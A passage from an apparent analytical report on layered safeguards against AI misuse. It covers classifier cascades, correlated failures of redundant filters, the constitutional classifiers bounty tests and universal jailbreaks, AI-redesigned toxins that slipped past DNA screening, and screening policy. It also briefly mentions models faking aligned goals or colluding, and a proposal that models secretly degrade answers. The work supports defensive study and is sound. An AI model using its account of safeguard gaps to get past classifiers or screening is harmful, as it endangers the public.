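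A cascade is a useful compromise. The first filter is cheap to run, checks every message, and flags anything even slightly suspicious. A better but more expensive filter then checks only the flagged messages and decides which to block. Suppose the first filter flags 10% of legitimate messages and misses 1% of harmful ones, while the second flags 1% and misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the company wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate messages and misses about 11% of harmful ones, while running the expensive filter on only about a tenth of its traffic. The first filter has to miss very few harmful messages, because the second never checks the ones it misses.

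### One path or several

Miss rates multiply only when an attacker has to get past every safeguard. An attacker who can choose between two routes needs only one that works. Engineers draw this as a fault tree, which starts with the harm and works back to its causes. "AND" means all the listed failures must happen, and "OR" means one is enough. The probabilities in this tree are illustrative.

- **Patients come to harm** if both of these happen (AND):
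  - The hospital's backups fail to restore the records in time: 0.2
  - **An intruder gets in** by either route (OR):
    - **Through a software flaw**, if all three safeguards fail (AND):
      - The chatbot's classifier misses the request: 0.1
      - Account monitoring misses the user: 0.2
      - The hospital has not installed the repair: 0.3
    - **With a stolen password**, if the hospital's second login check fails: 0.05

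The software route succeeds with probability 0.006. If the intruder tries both routes and they are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.994 × 0.95), or about 5.6%. Multiplying by 0.2 for the backups gives a 1.1% chance of harm.

Making the classifier ten times better reduces that figure only to about 1.0%, because the password route is still open. Halving the backups' failure rate reduces the figure to about 0.6%, because backups protect against both routes. The tree is therefore useful for deciding where to spend money, even when the exact numbers are doubtful. A second chatbot without a classifier would add another branch.

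A safeguard also gives no protection against a problem it can't detect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) simulates an insurance company's assistant with assumed detection rates. The model refuses 60% of one kind of direct attack, an input filter catches 70%, and an output filter catches 50%. Together they let through 6%. But all three are useless when an employee asks for a file from somebody else's case, since the request and the answer both look ordinary. Only a check on who may open the file helps, and it reduces the share of these requests that succeed from 100% to 2%. With the input and output filters running, the assistant also wrongly blocks 4.9% of legitimate requests.

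Darapaneni and colleagues warn that safeguards built on the same model family may fail together, and so may filters that handle the same language badly. A company that tests its safeguards only in English could therefore overestimate how much protection they give together in other languages.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence comes from ordinary software. Engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions, and using the majority answer. Some supporters argued that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

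*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

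Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right results in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that there would have been only about 126 such cases, a tenth as many.

Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. To decide whether three points lay on a straight line, for instance, a program could check whether the angle between them was 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that others had made. Shared teaching at one university doesn't explain the common faults, because all those the researchers had examined involved programs from both universities.

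The experiment used one small problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that separate versions might be less reliable together than the theory predicted, not that they were useless. Supporters of the method objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work.

### Shared errors among AI models

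Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The experiment covered 23 models from several companies, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

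The agents also shared some misunderstandings. Many calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes a different circle. Even when two programs came from different agent systems, if both failed some cases, they failed exactly the same ones more than half the time.

Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that used the majority answer failed 131 times. However, one very bad program caused more than half of all individual failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that program, which a longer acceptance test might have rejected.

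Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 224 programming problems to twelve models and combined the resulting programs by majority vote. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five, only 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30%.

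In their results, using a different model helped much more than giving the same model different instructions, which suggests that a company gains little by asking one model to check a message in three ways. Failures were also more closely correlated on unusual inputs at the limits of what a program had to handle. Attackers look for such inputs, so tests on typical messages may underestimate how often filters fail together.

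Three programs that decide by majority vote fail when two of them are wrong, but three filters that can each block a message fail only when all three miss it. The percentages from the experiments therefore don't apply directly to a chatbot's safeguards, though the experiments are good evidence that AI models share errors.

It is unclear whether better models will reduce the problem. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in ways more distinct from other models, but Goel and colleagues, cited by Ghanem, found that errors became more correlated as models became more capable. The two projects used different tasks and measures, and many of the models in the newer one, such as GPT-4.1-mini, are well behind those of late 2026. A company would be wise to measure the correlation again whenever it replaces a model.

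A classifier from another vendor may not be independent. Ghanem points out that vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same underlying model. A check that works in a different way should be more independent. Neither an installed security update nor a DNA supplier's check on its customers depends on how someone phrased a question to a chatbot.

### Do alignment methods share weaknesses?

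The same question applies to the methods that developers use to make models behave well in the first place. Dung and Mai compared seven of these methods against seven conditions in which a method might fail:

1. Developers won't accept the extra cost or lower performance.
2. AI abilities become extreme or increase in sudden jumps.
3. Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
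4. AI systems collude with one another.
5. Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely.
6. Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
7. Models apply what they learned in training in dangerous ways elsewhere.

| Method | How it works | May fail under | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | |
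| AI feedback | A model rates answers using written principles | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | |
| Weak-to-strong training | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | |
| Debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | 3, 7 | |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2, 4 |
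| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into easier ones for AI models, then train a stronger model on the results | 1, 7 | |

The three methods at the top are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. A developer who adds AI feedback to human feedback therefore gets little extra protection against these seven conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, the last condition, so they might work well together if developers can make debate work in practice.

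Dung and Mai's analysis is a set of reasoned judgements, which they call exploratory. It doesn't estimate how likely any condition is, so a method with two weaknesses isn't necessarily safer than one with five. The table and the text are also inconsistent in places. According to the text, models trained by iterated amplification may deceive or collude, but the table marks the method as free of both problems. The analysis leaves out monitoring and other safeguards that limit the damage from a badly aligned model. These may be the best way to add protection that fails for different reasons than the methods analysed.

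### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its Constitutional Classifiers, which it placed around a model it had already trained to refuse dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two versions.

For the early version, 405 people were invited to try to break the safeguards for a reward of up to $15,000. They had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got it to answer all ten in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But this version refused far too many harmless requests.

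The researchers then trained a more practical version and tested it automatically. Jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The model's own training therefore failed to stop 86% of the attempts, and the classifiers missed about 5% of those. These figures already account for any correlation between the safeguards' failures, because the researchers tested the safeguards together.

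The protection increased refusals on Anthropic's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and raised computing costs by 23.7%. The most demanding human test used a different version from the one with the low refusal rate, so the two findings can't be combined into one result. Anthropic later reported that participants in its bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.

Universal jailbreaks matter because they cause correlated failures. An untrained person trying to make a weapon needs correct answers to many questions. If each question requires its own successful attack, the project may stop at any of them. A universal jailbreak makes the safeguards fail on nearly every question at once.

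### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the earlier design with three newer ones. They counted a high-risk weakness when an attack got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
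|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then the probe and a classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

The final design is a cascade. A linear probe checks every conversation and passes on about 5.5% of them. A separate classifier then reads those conversations, and the system combines the two scores to make a decision. According to Anthropic, the cascade adds about 1% to computing costs on traffic from one of its larger models.

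Tests that combined a probe with a classifier also support the idea that safeguards protect better together when their errors are less correlated. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, a probe and a small classifier stopped more attacks than two classifiers did, and took less computation to run. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and the classifier were less closely correlated than those of the two classifiers. The developers had trained all of them on similar examples, so using the model's internal calculations instead of the text seems to have been enough to make the probe's errors more independent of the classifier's.

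Cost clearly improved, but the improvement in protection is less certain. Testers found one high-risk weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final design. If they had found one more, its rate would have been slightly worse than the rates for the two designs before it. The tests also used different underlying models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between some tests. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

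Anthropic describes the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is correct compared with the 0.38% from 2025. But in the 2026 comparison, the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the drop was about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

These rates also depend on how strict a company makes its classifiers. For its more capable Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened the safety margin, so the classifiers block more harmless requests to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic explained in a post on the model's biology safeguards that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and expected many false positives. A biologist can therefore learn little about Fable 5 from the 0.05% figure, which comes from traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

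However, a false alarm can do less harm than a refusal. According to Anthropic, many users of the Fable models whose requests trigger a classifier get an answer from a less capable model. This makes a wide margin easier to justify, although a researcher who needs the stronger model is still worse off.

### Accidents in which every part works

The discussion so far treats an accident as a series of failures. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight, is known for arguing that accidents also arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed. In her view, safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who run it, so engineers can't establish it by checking the parts one at a time.

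Knight and Leveson had already noted in their 1986 paper that many faults in large systems lie in the connections between components, which their experiment with small programs could not test. They also noted that redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds components.

Anthropic's classifiers show two ways a system can fail even when each classifier works correctly. In the 2025 test, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answer, but the surrounding software kept delivering text for a short time afterwards. The second kind of failure can happen when separate classifiers check questions and answers. An answer can look harmless alone but be harmful as a reply to a particular question, so both classifiers can miss the problem. Checking the question and answer together more than halved the rate at which testers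 found serious weaknesses.

Interactions can also cause harm when nobody is misusing the product. For example, a hospital's security staff might ask a chatbot a series of urgent questions during an intrusion. If the pattern resembles an attacker's, account monitoring could close the account as designed, and the hospital would lose the chatbot when it most needs it. In a fault tree of misuse, the closure would count as a success for the monitoring.

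The arithmetic can account for part of Leveson's objection. Suppose a company's classifier misses 10% of attacks and, to save money, the company monitors only the accounts the classifier flags. Monitoring might catch 80% of the attackers it examines, but it never examines anyone the classifier missed. Together, the two safeguards let through at least 10% of attacks, rather than the 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% found by multiplying their miss rates. A developer would discover this by testing monitoring on the attacks the classifier missed.

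Other interactions are missing from the tree because the analysts never thought of them. Estimating the listed branches more precisely won't reveal the missing ones. If all the listed rates are right, the total is best read as a minimum for the risk, because it leaves those interactions out. People may also change their behaviour because of the calculation. A hospital that believes the chatbot stops 99% of attackers may delay its security updates, just as supporters of separate program versions were willing to accept less reliable programs.

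Very low estimates of a combination's miss rate deserve particular suspicion because they are hard to test directly. To be 95% confident that a combination misses fewer than 0.6% of attacks, testers need about 500 independent attempts in which no attack succeeds. For a miss rate below one in a million, they need about three million. Testers can instead multiply the miss rates of individual safeguards, measured in smaller tests, but this assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify that assumption when the required failure rate is extremely low.

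Layer arithmetic is therefore still useful for comparing options despite Leveson's objection, but it can't prove that a system is safe. It can show that better backups would help more than a better classifier, or that a third filter of the same kind would add little. To find interactions between safeguards, somebody has to examine what each one passes to the next and test them together, as Anthropic did when it paid people to attack the whole product.

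No one can do that for the whole chain from a chatbot to a hospital, but neighbouring organisations in the chain could test the links between them. A developer could give a trusted security team the answers that its classifiers missed in testing. The team could then try to use those answers to attack a copy of a hospital's network that has the hospital's usual updates, login checks and backups. This test would measure how well the hospital's defences work against attacks that the chatbot fails to stop, and staff might notice a problem that neither organisation had thought to include in its fault tree.

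## Preventing biological misuse beyond the AI model

Biological misuse takes more steps than an attack on a hospital's computers, and more of those steps are physical. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot, or a dangerous design from an AI tool for proteins, still needs genetic material, usually ordered from a company that makes DNA, as well as a laboratory and the skill to work in it. Even if they succeed, doctors and health officials may notice the outbreak early enough to limit it.

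| Stage | Who can act | What they can see | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer or protein design | The developer of the chatbot or design tool | Questions, answers and account history, if the model runs on the developer's servers | Anything people do with a downloaded model |
| DNA order | The supplier and the maker of its screening software | What the customer wants and who the customer claims to be | Dangerous sequences the software doesn't recognise, and false identities |
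| Laboratory work | Research institutions, funders and operators of automated laboratories | Projects, staff and materials | People who work outside any institution, and insiders who passed their vetting |
| Detecting an outbreak | Doctors, testing laboratories and health agencies | Patients and test results | Early cases that look like an ordinary illness |
| Response | Governments, hospitals and vaccine makers | How the disease spreads and whom it harms | People who fall ill before treatments or vaccines reach them |

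Biosecurity specialists pay most attention to orders for synthetic DNA, the step at which a digital design becomes a physical substance. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from an American think tank, compared DNA orders with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, and few companies can make gene-length DNA well. DNA suppliers also learn what the customer wants to make, whereas pipette sellers learn almost nothing about the buyer's intentions.

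In the laboratory, safeguards depend on funders and institutions. A July 2026 US policy published by ASPR (2026), a federal health agency, says that nobody should support research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in ways that could significantly endanger Americans. It also sets conditions for federally funded research abroad. Funders can enforce such rules on scientists who want grants, but not on someone who works alone and pays for their own research.

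The last two stages do more to reduce harm than to prevent it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring systems. It also discusses attribution, or working out who caused an outbreak, as a way to deter attackers. Response can be very slow. According to IFP, even the fastest vaccine rollout in history, for COVID-19, left low-income countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage. But vaccines and prepared hospitals also help against natural outbreaks, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes.

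### Why the Frontier Model Forum looks beyond the model

In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* applied the industry's five groups of safeguards to biology. It covers chatbots and biological tools (AI models trained on biological data such as protein sequences). Developers of these two kinds of product have different options.

All the Forum's members mention refusal training and automated monitoring in their frameworks for general-purpose models. For biological tools, both approaches were still theoretical when the Forum wrote, partly because dangerous protein outputs are hard to define. Developers of biological tools do filter training data and control access, but a protein-design tool may lack the two safeguards that chatbot developers use most. In that case, preventing misuse depends more on the DNA supplier.

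Some proposed safeguards for chatbots could themselves cause harm. A developer could train a model on plausible but false instructions for dangerous procedures, or have it secretly give worse answers to users who seem suspicious. The Frontier Model Forum lists both ideas as experimental and warns that they could mislead legitimate researchers. A biologist may base an experiment on a subtly wrong answer, whereas a refusal would at least leave them free to look elsewhere.

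The Forum gives three reasons for adding measures outside the model:

1. **No single safeguard covers the whole pathway.** Several imperfect ones can cover different parts of it, and they also offer some insurance if developers have misjudged the risk.
2. **Abilities spread.** As training gets cheaper, other developers can build similar models without safeguards.
3. **Model safeguards have technical limits,** especially when users can retrain the model.

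The most convincing reason to add safeguards beyond the AI model is that a DNA supplier can check an order whichever model the customer used. Combining safeguards also gives more protection if they fail for different reasons, but the same progress in AI could both give people better advice and produce designs that screening software fails to recognise.

Besides DNA screening, the taxonomy lists identity checks for buyers of specialised equipment, vetting of staff who handle dangerous pathogens, oversight of automated laboratories, export controls and secure networks for sharing warnings. Each has a weakness. For example, vetting can't reliably predict what an employee will do in five years, and export controls don't cover materials that never cross a border. The Forum suggests that AI developers could help by reporting misuse they observe to DNA suppliers and by improving the suppliers' software.

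The Forum's members have an interest in other industries operating and paying for safeguards. That is a reason to ask what the AI companies themselves contribute, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The Paraphrase Project

In 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity at the University of Washington. He wondered whether freely available protein-design tools could redesign a known toxin so that DNA suppliers would no longer recognise it.

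When a scientist orders DNA, the supplier's software normally compares the order with sequences linked to toxins and pathogens before the company makes the DNA. Governments keep lists of dangerous agents, but Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that the lists don't specify the agents' sequences. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), therefore built a shared database.

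Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, started with ricin, a plant toxin, and worked entirely on computers. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they sent redesigned sequences to four DNA companies for screening and that virtually all the sequences passed. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council held up their paper and advised them not to distribute it.

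They now had to repair the flaw without advertising it. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff, who deal with "zero-days", software flaws that attackers could use before the maker has a repair. The team adopted a similar procedure:

1. **Limit who knows.** Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, asked whom they could safely tell and how dangerous the information was. They brought in people who could help or who already knew enough to repeat the work.
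2. **Warn those who can act.** The team contacted the IGSC and biosecurity experts in federal agencies, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025).
3. **Test more widely.** They designed new variants, ran them through the software and used the failures to improve it.
4. **Distribute the repair.** After ten months of confidential work, DNA suppliers around the world received a patch.
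5. **Publish.** The paper appeared in *Science* on October 2, 2025, once suppliers had widely adopted the patches.

The wider test covered 72 harmful proteins, including ricin, botulinum toxin and proteins that help viruses infect people. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the team generated about 76,000 variants. Four screening programs flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned versions. After the patches, they missed about 3%.

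The 3% figure may not describe all 76,000 variants. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) claims the large improvement for variants that were more likely to keep working like the original protein, which are the ones that matter most. The researchers also used computer predictions to judge which variants were likely to work, so nobody knows how many of the missed ones would be toxic, and many might do nothing.

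Natalio Krasnogor, a synthetic biologist at Newcastle University, called the paper's account of its strengths and limits "quite honest" and said people should take the risk seriously, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, who worked on the project, said that "close to zero" people had tried to order malicious proteins. The patch therefore closed a gap before anyone was known to have used it, and it's impossible to count the attacks it prevented.

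### Sharing the data without giving it away

Other scientists need data and code to check a paper's results, but here the data could have helped an attacker. Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that researchers could build on the work, while others wanted to withhold more.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise, which sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. A researcher who wants the restricted parts applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, and states their identity, employer and purpose. If a committee of biosecurity experts approves the request, the researcher signs an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

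The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material when the danger has passed and to hand its role to another trusted organisation if it closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for dangerous information.

AI companies could use something similar for jailbreaks, which they now share mainly with one another. A university researcher outside the Frontier Model Forum could apply to see a collection of jailbreaks without the collection being made public. The committee would need to decide quickly, though, because a jailbreak can go out of date much faster than a list of proteins.

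### How long the patch will last

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reports how the team's own patch performed on a harder version of the test. Two of the four patched programs performed well without further changes. The third missed too many dangerous sequences and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

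Separate laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests, according to Wittmann and colleagues, that the design tools tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and gets past the updated software. They expect this to change as the tools improve, and they want software that predicts what a sequence does instead of measuring how closely it resembles a known danger. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins as the easiest case. By July, no such system was ready for routine use.

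Several of the study's researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, so they were partly judging their own products. They had to be involved because nobody else could change the software. The study identifies the programs only by number, so a supplier can't tell from it which one is best to buy.

The project is a good example of a lesson from one product helping a different industry. Many of the protein-design tools are open source, so Microsoft couldn't have withdrawn them or made every user install a filter. But the makers of a few screening programs could update their software for many suppliers at once. They also weren't Microsoft's competitors, which probably made it easier to share the problem with them than it would be for two chatbot companies to tell each other about an embarrassing failure.

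According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio is an early demonstration of a watermark for AI-generated proteins, a hidden mark that doesn't stop the protein from working. A supplier that finds the mark would know that the order came from a participating AI tool. The watermark can supplement screening but not replace it, because orders from other tools would carry no mark.

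### Who has to screen DNA orders

A patch protects only the suppliers that screen orders. In 2006, a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) later agreed on common checks, and the US government published guidance in 2010, but both were voluntary. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes how governments have since moved towards binding rules. Few of those rules were fully in force by December 2026.

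| Place | Situation in late 2026 | Whom the rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy issued on November 5, 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Federally funded life scientists and, through them, their suppliers |
| European Union | Biotech Act proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue |
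| United Kingdom | Guidance from 2024 | Nobody is bound by it |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms | Would cover private suppliers |
| China | No national rule | Some large suppliers, including BGI, follow the IGSC's checks voluntarily |

The American policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Under the new rules, researchers with federal money will have to buy from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains what a supplier has to do:

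- run orders through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- check who the customer is;
- report suspicious orders to the federal authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also run its own tests of suppliers and software. The rules extend to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a customer's laboratory. Except for limited offline use, these machines will have to block any job that verified software hasn't authorised. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The United States has turned a loose guideline into something close to a standard, as those terms are used for AI, with an outside body that tests compliance and serious penalties for violations.

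The largest gap is research without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that such research makes up 25% of human-pathogen research in the United States. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, adds that makers of older benchtop machines don't have to replace or buy them back. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

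Congress could pass a law that covers the whole market. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were pending in November, and NTI wants legislators to combine them. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Their companies would pay little of the cost, but major American DNA suppliers, which would pay more, have also endorsed a law for the whole market.

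Suppliers that screen have a commercial reason to want a screening requirement for all suppliers, because competitors that skip the checks can offer lower prices and faster delivery. The cost of screening may be falling, however. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted customer checks cost $1.18 each, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate.

### How many suppliers are enough?

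*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without publicising it, so the true share could be higher. Many suppliers are in countries that have never set a screening rule, often because the government hasn't considered one. In tests with staged orders, suppliers with screening policies have sometimes shipped material they should have questioned.

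IFP counts only companies that make gene-length DNA, of which there are roughly 200. About a quarter are in the United States, a third in China and 11% in the EU, so rules in those three places would reach about 70% of them. In IFP's model of an attacker's choices, raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers makes little difference, but protection improves rapidly above 50% or 60%. IFP's proposed targets are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and for 90% to correctly identify dangerous orders in realistic tests.

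If 80% of suppliers screened orders and each caught 90% of dangerous ones, a dangerous order placed with a random supplier would have a 72% chance of being caught. If only 10% screened equally well, the chance would be 9%. These figures are too optimistic if attackers can tell which suppliers screen, because attackers don't choose at random.

IFP therefore opposes public lists of the suppliers that screen. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden tracking device that reduced car theft in American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. The comparison supports secrecy better than it supports the 80% target, since in IFP's own model, DNA screening with such low coverage would have almost no effect.

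The US health department will maintain a public list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Scientists need such a list to follow a rule to buy from approved companies. A company's absence from the list could suggest that it is free to skip the checks, but a law that covered every supplier would mostly remove this problem.

### Is laboratory skill the real barrier?

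Some critics think model safeguards matter little in biology because information was never the main obstacle. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A beginner with perfect instructions may still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that an experiment has gone wrong. FAS (2026), an American science policy organisation, reported that tacit knowledge also makes it hard to measure how much AI helps.

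Two controlled studies published in 2026 tried to measure how much AI models help people with biology tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Their tasks together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

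This result supports the critics, but less strongly than it first appears. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. So few finished that the trial couldn't have detected a moderate benefit on that measure. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the novices' chances of success or more than doubled them.

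The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, covered only work that people can do on a computer. It compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The researchers also had results for four of the sets from experts using only the internet, and the novices with AI outperformed the experts on three of those four.

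Together, the studies suggest that the AI models of 2025 helped beginners much more with knowledge than with hands-on laboratory work. The critics are therefore right that getting a good answer from a chatbot is far from being able to make a weapon. But more capable models have been released since both studies. A beginner who can show a newer model what is happening at the bench, or leave more of the work to an automated laboratory, may need less skill.

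The objection also applies mainly to beginners. A trained biologist already has the laboratory skill and might benefit more from a design or a solution to an unfamiliar problem. The AI industry's common biological threshold covers only people with limited expertise, so a model could fall below it and still help a trained biologist. DNA screening has an advantage here because the supplier checks a professor's order in the same way as a student's.

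Developers should still weigh the drawbacks of restricting models. If a lack of laboratory skill stops most beginners anyway, a classifier that blocks many ordinary biology questions adds little protection and slows the people who develop vaccines. Strict limits are easier to justify for the few kinds of help that would make a difference to someone who can already do the work. Researchers could identify these by repeating the laboratory trial with current models, harmless organisms, and participants who have some training. Enough participants should finish to allow a meaningful comparison.

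## Limiting harm through products that lack the safeguard

Displacement occurs when users blocked by one chatbot move to another product that does not block them. Because of this, a company that counts only its own refusals will overestimate how much harm it has prevented.

### Counting the people who switch

Set the harm that would happen without any restriction at 1, and suppose that every attempt at misuse contributes equally to it. Four numbers then determine what a restriction achieves:

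- **s** is the share of attempts that go to restricted products.
- **b** is the fraction of those attempts that the restriction blocks.
- **d** is the fraction of blocked users who switch to an unrestricted product.
- **u** is how likely a switched attempt is to succeed, compared with the same attempt on the restricted product without the block.

The restriction stops s × b of the harm at first. A fraction d × u of that harm then comes back through other products, so the total falls by s × b × (1 − d × u).

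Suppose that s = 0.8, b = 0.9, d = 0.5 and u = 0.8. The company and others with the same restriction block 72% of all attempts. But half the blocked users switch to products without the restriction and do 80% as well there, so 40% of the blocked harm returns and total harm falls by only 43%. These numbers and the variations in the table are illustrative.

| What changes | Fall in harm |
|---|---|
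| Nothing (the case above) | 43% |
| The restriction blocks every attempt it sees (b = 1) | 48% |
| Only a quarter of blocked users switch (d = 0.25) | 58% |
| The other products are half as useful as before (u = 0.4) | 58% |
| Every product adopts the restriction, so nobody can switch (s = 1, d = 0) | 90% |
| Everyone switches to an equally good product (d = 1, u = 1) | 0% |

A perfect classifier adds only about five percentage points, while applying the same imperfect restriction to every product more than doubles the benefit, because it covers more attempts and leaves blocked users without an unrestricted product to switch to. This is the best numerical argument for shared guidelines, although no guideline is likely to cover every open-weight model.

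The simple version treats all users alike, which probably makes restrictions look more effective than they are. Suppose one blocked user in ten is a determined attacker who always switches products, and these attackers would cause half the harm. The other blocked users switch only 20% of the time. With the other numbers unchanged, counting each user equally gives d = 0.28 and a fall of 56%, while weighting users by the harm they would cause gives d = 0.6 and a fall of 37%.

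Honest users also switch products. If the classifier blocks a security researcher by mistake, the researcher may move permanently to a competitor, so a company can lose customers over a restriction that prevents little harm.

### How often do people switch?

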